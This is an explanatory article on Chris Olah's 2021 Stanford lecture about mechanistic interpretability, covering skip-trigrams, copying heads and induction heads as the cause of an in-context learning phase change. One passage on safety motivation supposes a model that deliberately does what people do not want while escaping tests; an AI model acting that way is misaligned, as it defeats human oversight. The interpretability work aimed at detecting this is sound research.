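# Chris Olah's 2021 Stanford CS25 lecture on transformer circuits and induction heads

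## The course, the speaker and the opening puzzle

In November 2021 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a guest lecture at Stanford University about what happens inside transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. His field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) back into algorithms that people can understand. He started with a sudden change during training, when a model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. He proposed that a component he and his colleagues call the induction head causes this change.

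The lecture was part of CS25, a Stanford seminar that three instructors created and taught in fall 2021, according to one of them in the introductory session, *Transformers United*. Most meetings were talks by visiting researchers. Mark Chen of OpenAI spoke on GPT-3 in September, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke the week before Olah. Stanford scheduled Olah's talk, "Interpretability with transformers", for Monday 15 November. Before enrolling, students had to understand attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. The readings for the day were an article on neurons in a model of images and text and an older one on interpreting vision models. Neither covered the lecture's actual subject, on which Olah's group had not yet published.

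Olah spoke over Zoom. In the recording, Stanford CS25's *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, he says he had spent about eight years reverse engineering vision models and had turned to language models only that year. This was his first public talk on the new ideas, which were "still a little bit confused" for him. He credited his colleagues at Anthropic, especially Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage. At the end he told the students that they need not keep the material secret, but asked them to be thoughtful about it because it was unpublished and probably a month or two from coming out. He rounded numbers and skipped some slides for lack of time.

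### How a transformer predicts text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 2.30 nats if it was one tenth. Cutting the loss by a given number of nats always multiplies the probability by the same factor.

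*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the first paper from this work, describes how a transformer works in terms that the lecture also uses. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. At the end, an unembedding turns the total into logits.

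A layer of an ordinary transformer has two parts:

- several attention heads, which work side by side and move information from earlier tokens to the present one
- an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 such layers. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so a model can use earlier text only through them.

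### Reverse engineering a network

Olah compared a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which runs but is hard for people to read. The task is to recover something like the source code. He likened neurons, the network's individual computing units, to variables or registers. *Visualizing Weights*, a February 2021 article in a series on vision models, had already made the comparison to a compiled program, with the weights as assembly instructions.

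His example was a car-detecting neuron that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs (*Zoom In*, 2020). The neuron takes input from neurons in the previous layer, including one that detects wheels and one that detects windows. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position in a patch of the image. The weights from the wheel neuron are positive at the bottom of the patch and negative at the top, so a wheel counts towards a car only if it is low down. The weights from the window neuron are positive at the top and negative at the bottom. The weights can be read as a rule that a car has windows on top, wheels at the bottom and chrome in the middle.

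Olah told the students that this was generally true, and that anyone who put enough work into studying a network's weights would find meaningful algorithms there. *Zoom In* is more cautious. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads its information about cars across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called neurons with several unrelated meanings a major challenge for their approach. The language models that Olah analyzed later in the lecture have no MLP layers, and therefore no neurons of this sort, so he did not face that difficulty there.

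One of Olah's two reasons for doing the work was curiosity about what gradient descent had found. Nobody can write by hand a program that does what GPT-3 does, but gradient descent finds one by adjusting the model's parameters step by step.

The other reason was safety. People can test a model only for the failures they have thought of. Olah asked how anyone would discover the rest, especially the pathological cases in which a model is in some sense deliberately doing something people do not want. The only way he could see was to understand what goes on inside the model. He did not argue for this strong claim in the lecture, but the technical part does not depend on it.

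### The jump in in-context learning

In-context learning is when a model uses what is in its prompt to get better at prediction, with no change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) drew wide attention to it with GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% when the prompt held only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. Olah found in-context learning the most striking thing about transformers. Researchers had devised complicated schemes for training networks to learn from a few examples, but large language models turned out to do it "without any effort at all".

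To measure the ability, he used a trick from an earlier paper by some of his colleagues. The trick is to plot a finished model's loss against position in the text, rather than the usual plot of loss against training time. The model can predict the first token only from how common each token is in general. For the second, it can also use the token before it. The loss keeps falling as more text becomes available, and how far it falls shows how much the model gets out of its context.

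Both plots come from one surface, which gives the loss at every training step and token position. Averaging over positions gives the familiar training curve, and fixing the training step at the end gives the curve along the text. The full surface shows more clearly than either plot that, during a short period of training, predictions of late tokens improve sharply while those of early tokens hardly change.

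Olah reduced this to a single number, the in-context learning score:

score = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

A higher score means a larger gain from context. (Olah subtracted the other way round, so his graph drops sharply where this score jumps.) Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later acknowledged in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Details such as the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token passages they used.

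The score is low at the start of training and rises slightly. Then, within a few hundred steps, it jumps to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Olah called the jump a phase change. The model's predictions keep improving afterwards, but they improve equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, so the gap between the two stays the same.

He reported the same jump across model sizes. He also plotted how quickly the loss falls from one position to the next throughout training, and a sharp line appeared at the same training step. Even the ordinary training curve has a small, easily overlooked bump there. Olsson and colleagues credit Olah with first discovering it, in a two-layer model.

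A difference of 0.4 nats is about 0.58 bits (0.4 divided by ln 2), or a probability ratio of about 1.5 (e^0.4). On a typical token, the model therefore assigns the right answer about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, for example 30% instead of 20%. This is an average, and individual tokens may gain far more or nothing.

Olah rounded the figure to half a bit and said it was roughly as if, at every other token, the model could sample twice and keep the better result. Two draws almost double the chance of hitting a fairly unlikely token, and a doubling is worth one bit. One bit at every other token averages half a bit per token, which is a factor of about 1.4. Because two draws don't quite double the chance, his comparison comes out slightly low, and he said himself that it was an underestimate.

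The score reaches 0.4 nats, but the jump itself is smaller. Olsson and colleagues later measured the score at below 0.15 nats before the phase change, so the phase change adds more than 0.25 nats, or a factor of about 1.3. That is still a large change for a few hundred steps of training.

### Learning, or conditioning on the prompt?

Before Olah reached the graphs, a questioner asked what "learning" meant here, given that no parameters change. Olah agreed that this was quite different from the usual notion of learning. The questioner then asked whether one could simply call it conditioning, as when a model conditions on the first five tokens of a sentence to predict the next five. Olah accepted that this was the formal setup. He said people speak of learning because one can put a small training set in the prompt and have the model perform the task.

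The questioner was not quite satisfied. Suppose a prompt reads "one plus one equals two, two plus three equals five", and someone has to complete "five plus three equals". The questioner argued that a person who fills in the answer already knew arithmetic, and the examples only told them what to do. Olah answered that this lies on a spectrum. In the arithmetic case, the model may have picked up from the prompt that the text consists of arithmetic problems. But if someone invents a nonsensical function, which the model can never have seen, and gives a few examples of it, the model can apply the function later in the same prompt. Olah granted that part of the disagreement was about words.

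The questioner's description fits much of what GPT-3 does. The examples in a TriviaQA prompt do not normally contain the answer to the next question, so they presumably help by showing what sort of answer to give. There is also some theoretical support for the description. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples in its prompt. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

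*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) makes a related point with coins. Suppose each training sequence records the flips of one of many coins with different biases. To predict well, a model has to work out from the flips so far which coin produced them, and its loss on a typical coin falls as the sequence gets longer. Ordinary next-token training is enough to produce this. Seen this way, getting the ability "for free" is less surprising than Olah suggested.

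Identification does not explain every case, though. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. The word's meaning was not in the parameters, so it had to come from the prompt. The term "conditioning" describes the input and output but not how the model gets from one to the other, which Olah wanted to explain.

His reply that there is a spectrum has held up well. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes a range from simple memory, through using context to resolve dependencies between words, to learning a task from examples. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates copying a nearby example from combining information across the prompt. They tracked models through training and found that the models prioritized the relevant parts of the prompt over conflicting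 examples long before their answers were better than chance. They concluded that in-context learning does not emerge as one uniform capability.

This last result matters for the lecture's score, which counts any gain from context, whether the model has learned a new function, recognised a familiar task or merely noticed that a name keeps coming up. Olsson and colleagues list this as a drawback of the measure. It also means that the puzzle does not depend on who was right in the exchange. Either way, something abruptly makes the model much better at using its context.

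### One layer or two

Olah hypothesised that when a model's behaviour changes so much in so short a time, some algorithm inside the model changes too. To check this, he needed to work out the algorithms from the model's parameters, which nobody could do for a full-sized language model.

He turned instead to attention-only transformers, which consist of an embedding, one or more layers of attention heads and an unembedding, with no MLP layers. He also left out biases (added constants) and layer normalisation (a rescaling step). Elhage and colleagues regard those two omissions as superficial, but they call dropping the MLP layers a very dramatic simplification. They dropped these layers partly because attention heads posed new problems that were easier to study in isolation, and partly because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

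Even an attention-only transformer goes through the phase change if it has two layers, but a one-layer model never does. The cause in these models must therefore depend on the second layer of heads. Olah began with the one-layer model.

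## The one-layer model: what a single layer of attention can do

Olah admitted that the one-layer attention-only transformer is a toy that nobody uses. He chose it because some algebra turns its parameters into tables that people can read. He went through the algebra quickly, then slowed down for examples.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

The usual description of an attention head has three steps:

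1. Multiply the residual stream vector x_j at each position j by a value matrix W_V. This gives a value vector for each token.
2. At each position i, take a weighted average of the value vectors. The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern. A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and the shares for each i add up to 1.
3. Multiply each average by an output matrix W_O and add the result to the residual stream at position i.

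Olah thought that this description hides the structure of a head. Steps 1 and 3 treat every position separately. Step 2 only mixes positions. The result is therefore the same whether the mixing comes at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and the two matrices can merge into one, W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues write the head's output as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x stands for the vectors at all positions. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, means that A acts across positions while W_O W_V acts on each vector by itself. Exercises that the Transformer Circuits Thread, the group's online publication, offers alongside the paper spell this out for a single position:

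h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention pattern A determines which positions the head takes information from. The matrix W_O W_V determines what information the head takes and how the head writes it. If two different tokens give all their attention to the same earlier token, the head writes the same vector at both.

The attention pattern comes from two more matrices. A query matrix W_Q turns the vector at position i into a query, and a key matrix W_K turns the vector at position j into a key. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. These two matrices also appear only as a product, so two merged matrices describe a head as completely as the four separate ones. The merged form is useful for understanding a model but would be very inefficient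 for running it, because in the paper's typical small models the merged matrices are 768 by 768, while each head works with vectors of only 64 numbers.

### Two tables for each head

With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, multiplying out the whole one-layer model gives a sum:

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) · t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) · t

Here t stands for the tokens, h indexes the heads, and Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because each term is one complete path from tokens to logits.

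The W_U W_E term is the direct path, which bypasses the attention heads. It depends only on the current token, so it can store only bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Every head contributes one further term, which two tables describe:

- **The QK circuit**, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, if both occur in the text.
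- **The OV circuit**, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the change in every possible next token's logit if the head attends to a given token.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries.

A student asked whether the QK circuit produces the attention between tokens. Olah said yes, but added that he was leaving out some detail about position. The student then asked about the OV circuit. Olah suggested assuming that the head attends to a token, regardless of how it came to do so. The OV circuit then describes how attending to that token affects the output. He said the formulas might make the two circuits look entangled, but they are separate matrices.

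The student also wondered whether only the OV circuit is supervised, since training has no target for where the QK circuit should attend. Olah replied that every part of a model is in some sense downstream of the same training signal, though the OV circuit perhaps gets it more directly. Training still adjusts the query and key matrices according to how the attention pattern affected the prediction.

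The separation also makes the model easier to analyze. If someone runs the model once, records its attention patterns and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Anthropic's researchers later used the same trick on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its main limitation, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, is that it leaves out why the heads attended where they did. On a multiple-choice question, their earlier analysis showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to the "B" in the prompt, but not how it picked that option. To find out, they also had to break down the attention scores, using the merged query-key matrix from the 2021 paper.

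The algebra also doesn't guarantee the two circuits are unrelated in practice, because training can shape them together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of describing attention in an 18-layer model. One learned together what information moves and how it moves, while the other settled on the information first. The joint description was easier to interpret and mostly more accurate. From experiments they call preliminary, they concluded that what moves and how it moves are probably coupled, and that researchers should study them together.

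### Reading the tables as skip-trigrams

A head's effect involves three tokens. The source is the earlier token that the head attends to, the destination is the present token that it attends from, and the output is the next token, whose logit it changes. The source appears in both tables, so one can pick a source and look up which destinations attend to it most and which outputs it makes more likely. The result is a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "source ... destination output" in which any number of tokens may come between the source and the destination.

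Olah began with the source "perfect". In the head he showed, the destinations that attend to it most strongly are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". The output that gains most is "perfect" itself, followed by words such as "super". If a text has used the word "perfect" and later reaches "are", the head makes "perfect" more likely to come next. His other examples work the same way:

| Source | Destination | Output that becomes more likely |
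|---|---|---|
| perfect | are | perfect |
| perfect | looks | super |
| large | using | large |
| large | contains | small |
| two | has | three |
| lambda | a backslash | lambda |
| nbsp | an ampersand | nbsp |

The "lambda" pattern comes from LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, where a backslash followed by "lambda" produces the Greek letter. The "nbsp" pattern comes from HTML, the markup language of web pages, where an ampersand followed by "nbsp" produces a non-breaking space. Most of these patterns repeat the source or something similar to it, but Elhage and colleagues also found a skip-trigram that does not. It runs from "Israel" to "K" to "nes", and the last two begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

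A student asked why some of the source tokens began with a space. Olah explained that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, includes the space in the token, so the same word can split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. In the paper's example, "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space but becomes "R" and "alph" when it doesn't, as at the start of a paragraph. Some heads partly specialise in this case, attending from "R" back to the whole word and predicting "alph".

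Elhage and colleagues compare this level of understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression. They write that no algorithmic mystery remains, but that the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

Even so, a list of skip-trigrams does not completely describe the model. Elhage and colleagues note that the attention a source token receives also depends on all the other tokens in the text, because softmax divides a fixed total among them. In an invented example, one of ten tokens has an attention score of 2 and the others have 0, so it gets 45% of the attention. If one of the others has a score of 5 instead, the first token's share falls to less than 5%, and the skip-trigram's effect almost disappears even though its table entries are unchanged.

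Heads can use such dependence on context. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences that contain two names and then repeat one of them. The models had to give the other name. A model with one head was split between the two names at about 50% each, while a model with two heads was always right. One of its heads attended to different places depending on which name was repeated. Position information, which the two tables leave out, also helped. Without it, accuracy was about 70%.

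### Bugs in the skip-trigrams

Splitting a skip-trigram across two tables can also make wrong predictions more likely. In one of Olah's examples, the source is "Lloyd". After "L", the head helps to complete "Lloyd" again, and after "C" it helps to complete "Catherine", probably because of the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. Both predictions are sensible, but the head must then also raise the probability of "Cloyd" and "Latherine".

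Some invented numbers show why. Suppose "L" gives 0.8 of its attention to the earlier "Lloyd", and "C" gives it 0.6. Suppose also that full attention to "Lloyd" raises the logit of "loyd" by 5 and that of "atherine" by 4. The effect on each logit is the attention multiplied by the full increase:

| Present token | Increase for "loyd" | Increase for "atherine" |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
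| C | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

After "C", this head gives more support to "Cloyd" than to "Catherine". Changing the numbers would not fix this. To favour only the two real names, the head would need zeros for "Latherine" and "Cloyd" and positive numbers for the other two. But every entry is the product of one number for the present token and one for the output, so a zero for either false name also forces a zero for one of the real names. Elhage and colleagues give "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" as a second example. A head that supports both also supports "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

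Olah told the students that such predictions seem weird until you realise that a giant table of skip-trigrams is producing them. The example demonstrates his method well, because the parameters explain errors that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. The paper doesn't measure how much these errors hurt the model's performance, but it suggests that accepting them is probably a good trade overall.

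He also said that the constraints of a one-layer model force it to make these errors. Later work shows that the constraint applies to a single head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) gives the same reason for it as the example above, namely that the OV circuit gets no information about which token is attending. Two heads together can avoid the problem, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), which Olah co-wrote. Applied to the Lloyd example, the solution would work like this:

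- One head always attends to the present token. It supports "loyd" after "L" and "atherine" after "C", whatever came earlier.
- The other head attends to "Lloyd" if that word has appeared, and then writes nothing. If it has not appeared, this head attends to the present token and cancels the support.

Together they favour the right endings only when "Lloyd" has occurred. Anthropic found this algorithm in a small model trained on skip-trigrams with a common source. The trained heads' roles were less distinct, though, and each head handled some of the skip-trigrams. The errors are still common in the models Olah's group trained on ordinary text.

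### A test for copying

Nobody can read billions of table entries, so Olah proposed summarising them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The OV circuit maps tokens to logits for the same set of tokens, so its eigenvalues can be interpreted directly. A positive eigenvalue means that there is a group of tokens, such as plural words, that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them, which is copying in a broad sense. A negative eigenvalue means that the tokens lower one another's logits, and an imaginary one means that the head raises the logits of unrelated tokens.

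One number then summarises the head:

copying score = (sum of the eigenvalues) ÷ (sum of their absolute values)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A head with the eigenvalues 3, 2 and −1 would score (3 + 2 − 1) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the score is 1. A random matrix should score about 0, because on average it has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

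By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in Olah's one-layer model were mainly copying. Elhage and colleagues report that they got the same impression from reading the tables directly.

In the lecture, Olah said that a head with only positive eigenvalues does nothing but copy, but the paper calls positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, not proof. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y, attending to X could change X's logit by −1 and Y's by +2, while attending to Y changes X's logit by −4 and Y's by +5. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the head gets a perfect score, yet attending to X makes X less likely. The paper describes such a matrix as copying "on average". The changes that tokens make to their own logits always add up to the sum of the eigenvalues (here −1 + 5 = 4), but individual tokens can still lower their own logits.

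One head can also do several jobs, which a single score may not show. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one. Olah also warned that the eigenvalue method breaks down in models with MLP layers, because these models are no longer mostly linear.

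### How much a single layer learns from context

The copying heads do a crude kind of in-context learning. A token that has appeared once will probably appear again, so these heads raise its predicted probability wherever it might fit. Usually two or three of the 12 heads respond mainly to position and handle short-range patterns, while nearly all the others copy. Olah found this striking because researchers had long struggled to get recurrent networks, an earlier kind of language model, to use distant text at all.

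The one-layer model uses much of its capacity for copying, but its in-context learning score is only about 0.1 nats, compared with about 0.4 for models that go through the phase change. A gain of 0.1 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.1, while a gain of 0.4 multiplies it by about 1.5. The one-layer model's heads estimate where a token might fit from general statistics about which words go together, without using what followed that token earlier in the same text.

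## The two-layer model and induction heads

In a one-layer model, every head works from the token embeddings alone. In a two-layer model, the second layer also receives the first layer's results through the residual stream. A second-layer head can therefore use what first-layer heads have gathered from other positions, including to compute where to attend. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and point out that without it, the second layer would only add more heads for skip-trigrams.

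### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the residual stream to form its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. Olah described the effects in the lecture, but the names come from the December 2021 paper:

- **Query composition:** the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, which determines what the present position matches.
- **Key composition:** the earlier head's output changes the keys, which determine what each source position can be matched on.
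- **Value composition:** the earlier head's output changes the values, which determine what information the later head moves.

Query and key composition change the attention pattern. With value composition, one head moves information from position 3 to position 7, say, and a later head moves it from 7 to 12. Olah called such a chain a virtual attention head. It has no separate parameters in the model, but it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit, found by multiplying the two heads' attention patterns together and their OV circuits together.

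Multiplying out the two-layer model gives the direct path and the individual heads, as before, plus a new term for every pair of a first-layer head h1 and a second-layer head h2. With W_OV short for W_O W_V, that term is

(A^h2 A^h1 ⊗ W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E) · t

With 12 heads in each layer, there are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs. (The automatic transcript of the Stanford CS25 recording has "124", probably an error for 144.)

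### Choosing which terms to study

To find out which terms matter, Olah's group removed whole groups of them and measured the loss. He skipped the procedure for lack of time, but Elhage and colleagues give it:

1. Run the model normally and record all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream. Only the direct path now affects the logits.
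3. Run it a third time, adding the outputs from step 2 and saving the new ones. The heads computed the step 2 outputs from the bare embeddings, so this run includes individual heads but no chains.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs from step 3. The second-layer heads computed these after the first layer had written its results, so the chains are now included too.

The fall in loss from one run to the next shows how much each group of terms contributes. Individual heads contributed by far the most, and the direct path was also quite useful. All the virtual heads together reduced the loss by only 0.3 nats. This is a factor of about 1.35 in probability, which is not negligible, but it averages only about 0.002 nats per pair of heads. Olah concluded that studying any one virtual head would explain very little.

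Individual heads in the second layer did much more than those in the first. Olah did not find this surprising, because second-layer heads can use the first layer's output to build their attention patterns. The procedure doesn't measure that advantage separately, because it keeps the attention patterns fixed. It therefore removes only value composition and leaves the effects of query and key composition.

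Elhage and colleagues looked for those effects in the parameters. For key composition, they calculated

‖W_Q^T W_K W_OV‖ ÷ (‖W_Q^T W_K‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value that random matrices would give. In the model they examined, one first-layer head stood out. It attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys.

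The original diagram showed no other significant composition, but a software bug had distorted it. The corrected version keeps this link and adds others. Two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How an induction head works

Seven of the 12 heads Olah examined in the two-layer model were copying, according to the eigenvalue test. He looked at their attention patterns on the opening of *Harry Potter* to see what they copied.

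Most of the time, the head Olah showed attended to a special token at the start of the text, where its value vector was almost zero, so it added very little. But when part of the text repeated, the head attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. For example, the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "D", the head attended to the earlier "urs", and at the later "urs" it attended to the earlier "ley". Similarly, at a later "Pot" it attended to the earlier "ters".

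Olah called this an induction head. It needs help from a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token. Suppose "Dursley" first occupies positions 10 to 12 and a new "D" appears at position 50:

1. **Position 11, first layer.** The previous-token head attends from "urs" to "D" and writes information that amounts to "preceded by D" in the residual stream at "urs".
2. **Position 12, first layer.** The same head writes "preceded by urs" at "ley".
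3. **Position 50, second layer.** The present token is "D". The induction head forms a query that matches "preceded by D".
4. **Position 11 matches.** Its key contains that information, so the induction head attends to "urs".
5. **The output.** The head's OV circuit copies the attended token, so the logit for "urs" goes up.

If the next token is "urs", the head repeats the process one position later, matching at position 12 and raising the logit for "ley". In general, the head completes the pattern A B ... A with B.

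The token "urs" plays different roles in the two circuits. It barely affects whether the head attends to position 11, because the match depends on the "D" before it, but it determines the prediction once the head attends there.

The algebra shows the same shift by one position. In a one-layer model, the attention score from position i to position j comes from the QK circuit's entry for their tokens, t_i and t_j. If a previous-token head p gives all its attention to the token just before, the second layer's score gains the term

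t_i^T · (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_OV^p W_E) · t_(j−1)

This compares the current token with the one before position j. The matrix in brackets again has an entry for every pair of tokens. In an induction head, the entries tend to be large where the two tokens are the same.

A one-layer model cannot do this because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens and their positions, and nothing at "urs" shows that "D" came before it. A single head could still learn to attend from "D" to "urs", but that association would be fixed in training. It would apply to every earlier "urs", whatever preceded it, and would not help with a new name.

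Elhage and colleagues tested this difference with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually go together does not help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

Olah mentioned that there are two ways to build an induction head, and that some models can use only the one described above. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the other in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this second method, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses query composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to the token at the new position. This works only if the residual stream contains information about position, which it did not in Olah's models.

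Some induction heads match a short phrase instead of a single token, which should help when a common word has been followed by several different words earlier in the text.

### Identifying induction heads from the parameters

An induction head must match a token with an earlier copy of itself and copy the token it attends to. Positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit indicate copying, as in the one-layer model, and positive eigenvalues in the version of the QK circuit that passes through the previous-token head indicate that tokens attend to matching tokens. Olah plotted the scores for these two properties against each other, and the induction heads clustered in the corner where both were high.

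Elhage and colleagues argued that this test was not circular, even though they had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition. Strong composition only means that the later head reads a lot of what the earlier one wrote. It does not imply that the eigenvalues are positive or that the OV circuit copies.

### The evidence that induction heads cause the jump

Olah hypothesized that the phase change, the puzzle from the start of the lecture, happens when induction heads form. Unlike the one-layer copying heads, an induction head uses what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Olah called this a far better algorithm.

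His most direct evidence came from ablation experiments in small models, in which his group removed attention heads at different points in training and measured the effect on the in-context learning score. Induction heads began to form at the start of the jump and were strong by the end. The heads whose removal reduced the score were induction heads, and Olah said they seemed to explain all of in-context learning in these models. He also noted that removing one induction head had the opposite effect, perhaps because it worked over shorter distances, and that many heads started turning into induction heads during the jump but only a few remained so.

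Ablation is good evidence of cause, because it changes the model and measures what happens. "All" is a little too strong, though. Olsson and colleagues write "almost all", and their version of the experiment has two features that affect how to read it:

- **Attention patterns stay the same.** Removing a head takes away what it contributes to later heads' outputs but not its influence on where they attend. The previous-token head therefore gets no credit for its part in the mechanism.
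- **The contributions do not simply add up.** Removing most of the other heads actually raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that if damage makes ordinary prediction worse, context has more left to contribute.

Neither point undermines the conclusion for small attention-only models. The only obvious alternative explanation in those models is simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have these and don't reach a high score.

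Olah had no ablations for large models. He showed that induction heads form at the same point in training as the jump, but said this was "only correlational". He still found it suggestive because induction heads should improve the prediction of late tokens. Any other mechanism behind the jump would have to appear in the same short window.

That is possible, however. Olsson and colleagues note that larger models have room for other kinds of composition, which might develop at the same time. The timing is also less precise for large models, because they saved these only each time the number of training steps doubled. Two changes that appear simultaneous could therefore be many steps apart.

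### Two live demonstrations

Even if induction heads cause the jump, it isn't obvious that copying could account for abilities such as translation. Olah opened an interactive tool to show the students two heads that seemed to do more than copy.

For the first, he gave a model a short introduction in French, followed by the same text in English: his name is Christopher and he is from Canada. In the second English sentence, one head attended as follows:

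| Present token | Token the head attends to | Next English word |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | je | I |
| I | suis | am |
| am | du | from |
| from | Canada | Canada |

At each step, the head attended to the French word whose translation came next. This is the induction pattern, except that the head matches words by meaning across two languages. Olah said such heads seemed to be a major reason the model could translate.

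The attention pattern shows that the head attends to the right place, but not how much it contributes to the answer. Olsson and colleagues examined both for a similar head in a 13-billion-parameter model. On balance, the head made the correct translation more likely, but it did not always directly raise the logit of the right word, even when it attended to the right place. They guessed that later layers process its output further.

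The second demonstration was a rule that Olah had made up. Each line had two words and a label. The first word was a colour or a month, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the label was "true" or "false". He described the rule as XOR (exclusive or), and "April dog" was true, which gives this table:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| **Month** | true | false |
| **Colour** | false | true |

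The correct label depends on both words. A month with an animal or a colour with a fruit is true, and the other two pairings are false. When the model had to label "April dog", the head attended to earlier lines with a month and an animal, especially those with the same month, and picked up "true" from them. Olah was confident that this nonsense problem had never appeared in the training data.

This is better evidence of flexibility than the translation example, because the model could not have memorised the answers. But it does not show that the model worked out the rule, because looking up a similar line is enough if the prompt contains an example of each combination. If the prompt had no line with a month and an animal, the closest lines would share only one category with "April dog". Both kinds would be labelled "false", so a lookup would give the wrong answer. Someone who had recognised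 the rule as XOR could still get it right.

Olsson and colleagues later published a variant in which each of the four combinations had its own number as a label. On a range of similar problems, the head they studied gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the four types. They describe their examples as anecdotal. A few well-chosen heads show that induction heads can do such things, but not how much of in-context learning works this way.

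### Do induction heads only copy?

Between the two demonstrations, a questioner asked whether these heads only copy the next token or can also recognise complex structure. Olah said they can do both, and that they can use longer stretches of context, match similar words and copy something more abstract than the literal token. He suggested the term "soft induction head" for a head that copies a translation.

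Olah admitted that this blurred the definition. In large models, his group checked whether a head behaved like an induction head, and many heads seemed to do increasingly abstract versions of the same thing.

Olsson and colleagues later agreed that their group's earlier use of the term had been vague, and they gave it a strict definition. An induction head must do two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

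- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the present token or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This definition is deliberately narrow, which lets researchers test whether the heads that copy random tokens also do the more abstract work. In the published examples they did, although the translation head copied only weakly. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

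Olsson and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, much as copying English text could be seen as translating English into English. Or the head may always do the same thing, with earlier layers supplying more abstract inputs, such as similar vectors for a French word and its English equivalent.

### Nearest neighbours, LSTMs and scaling laws

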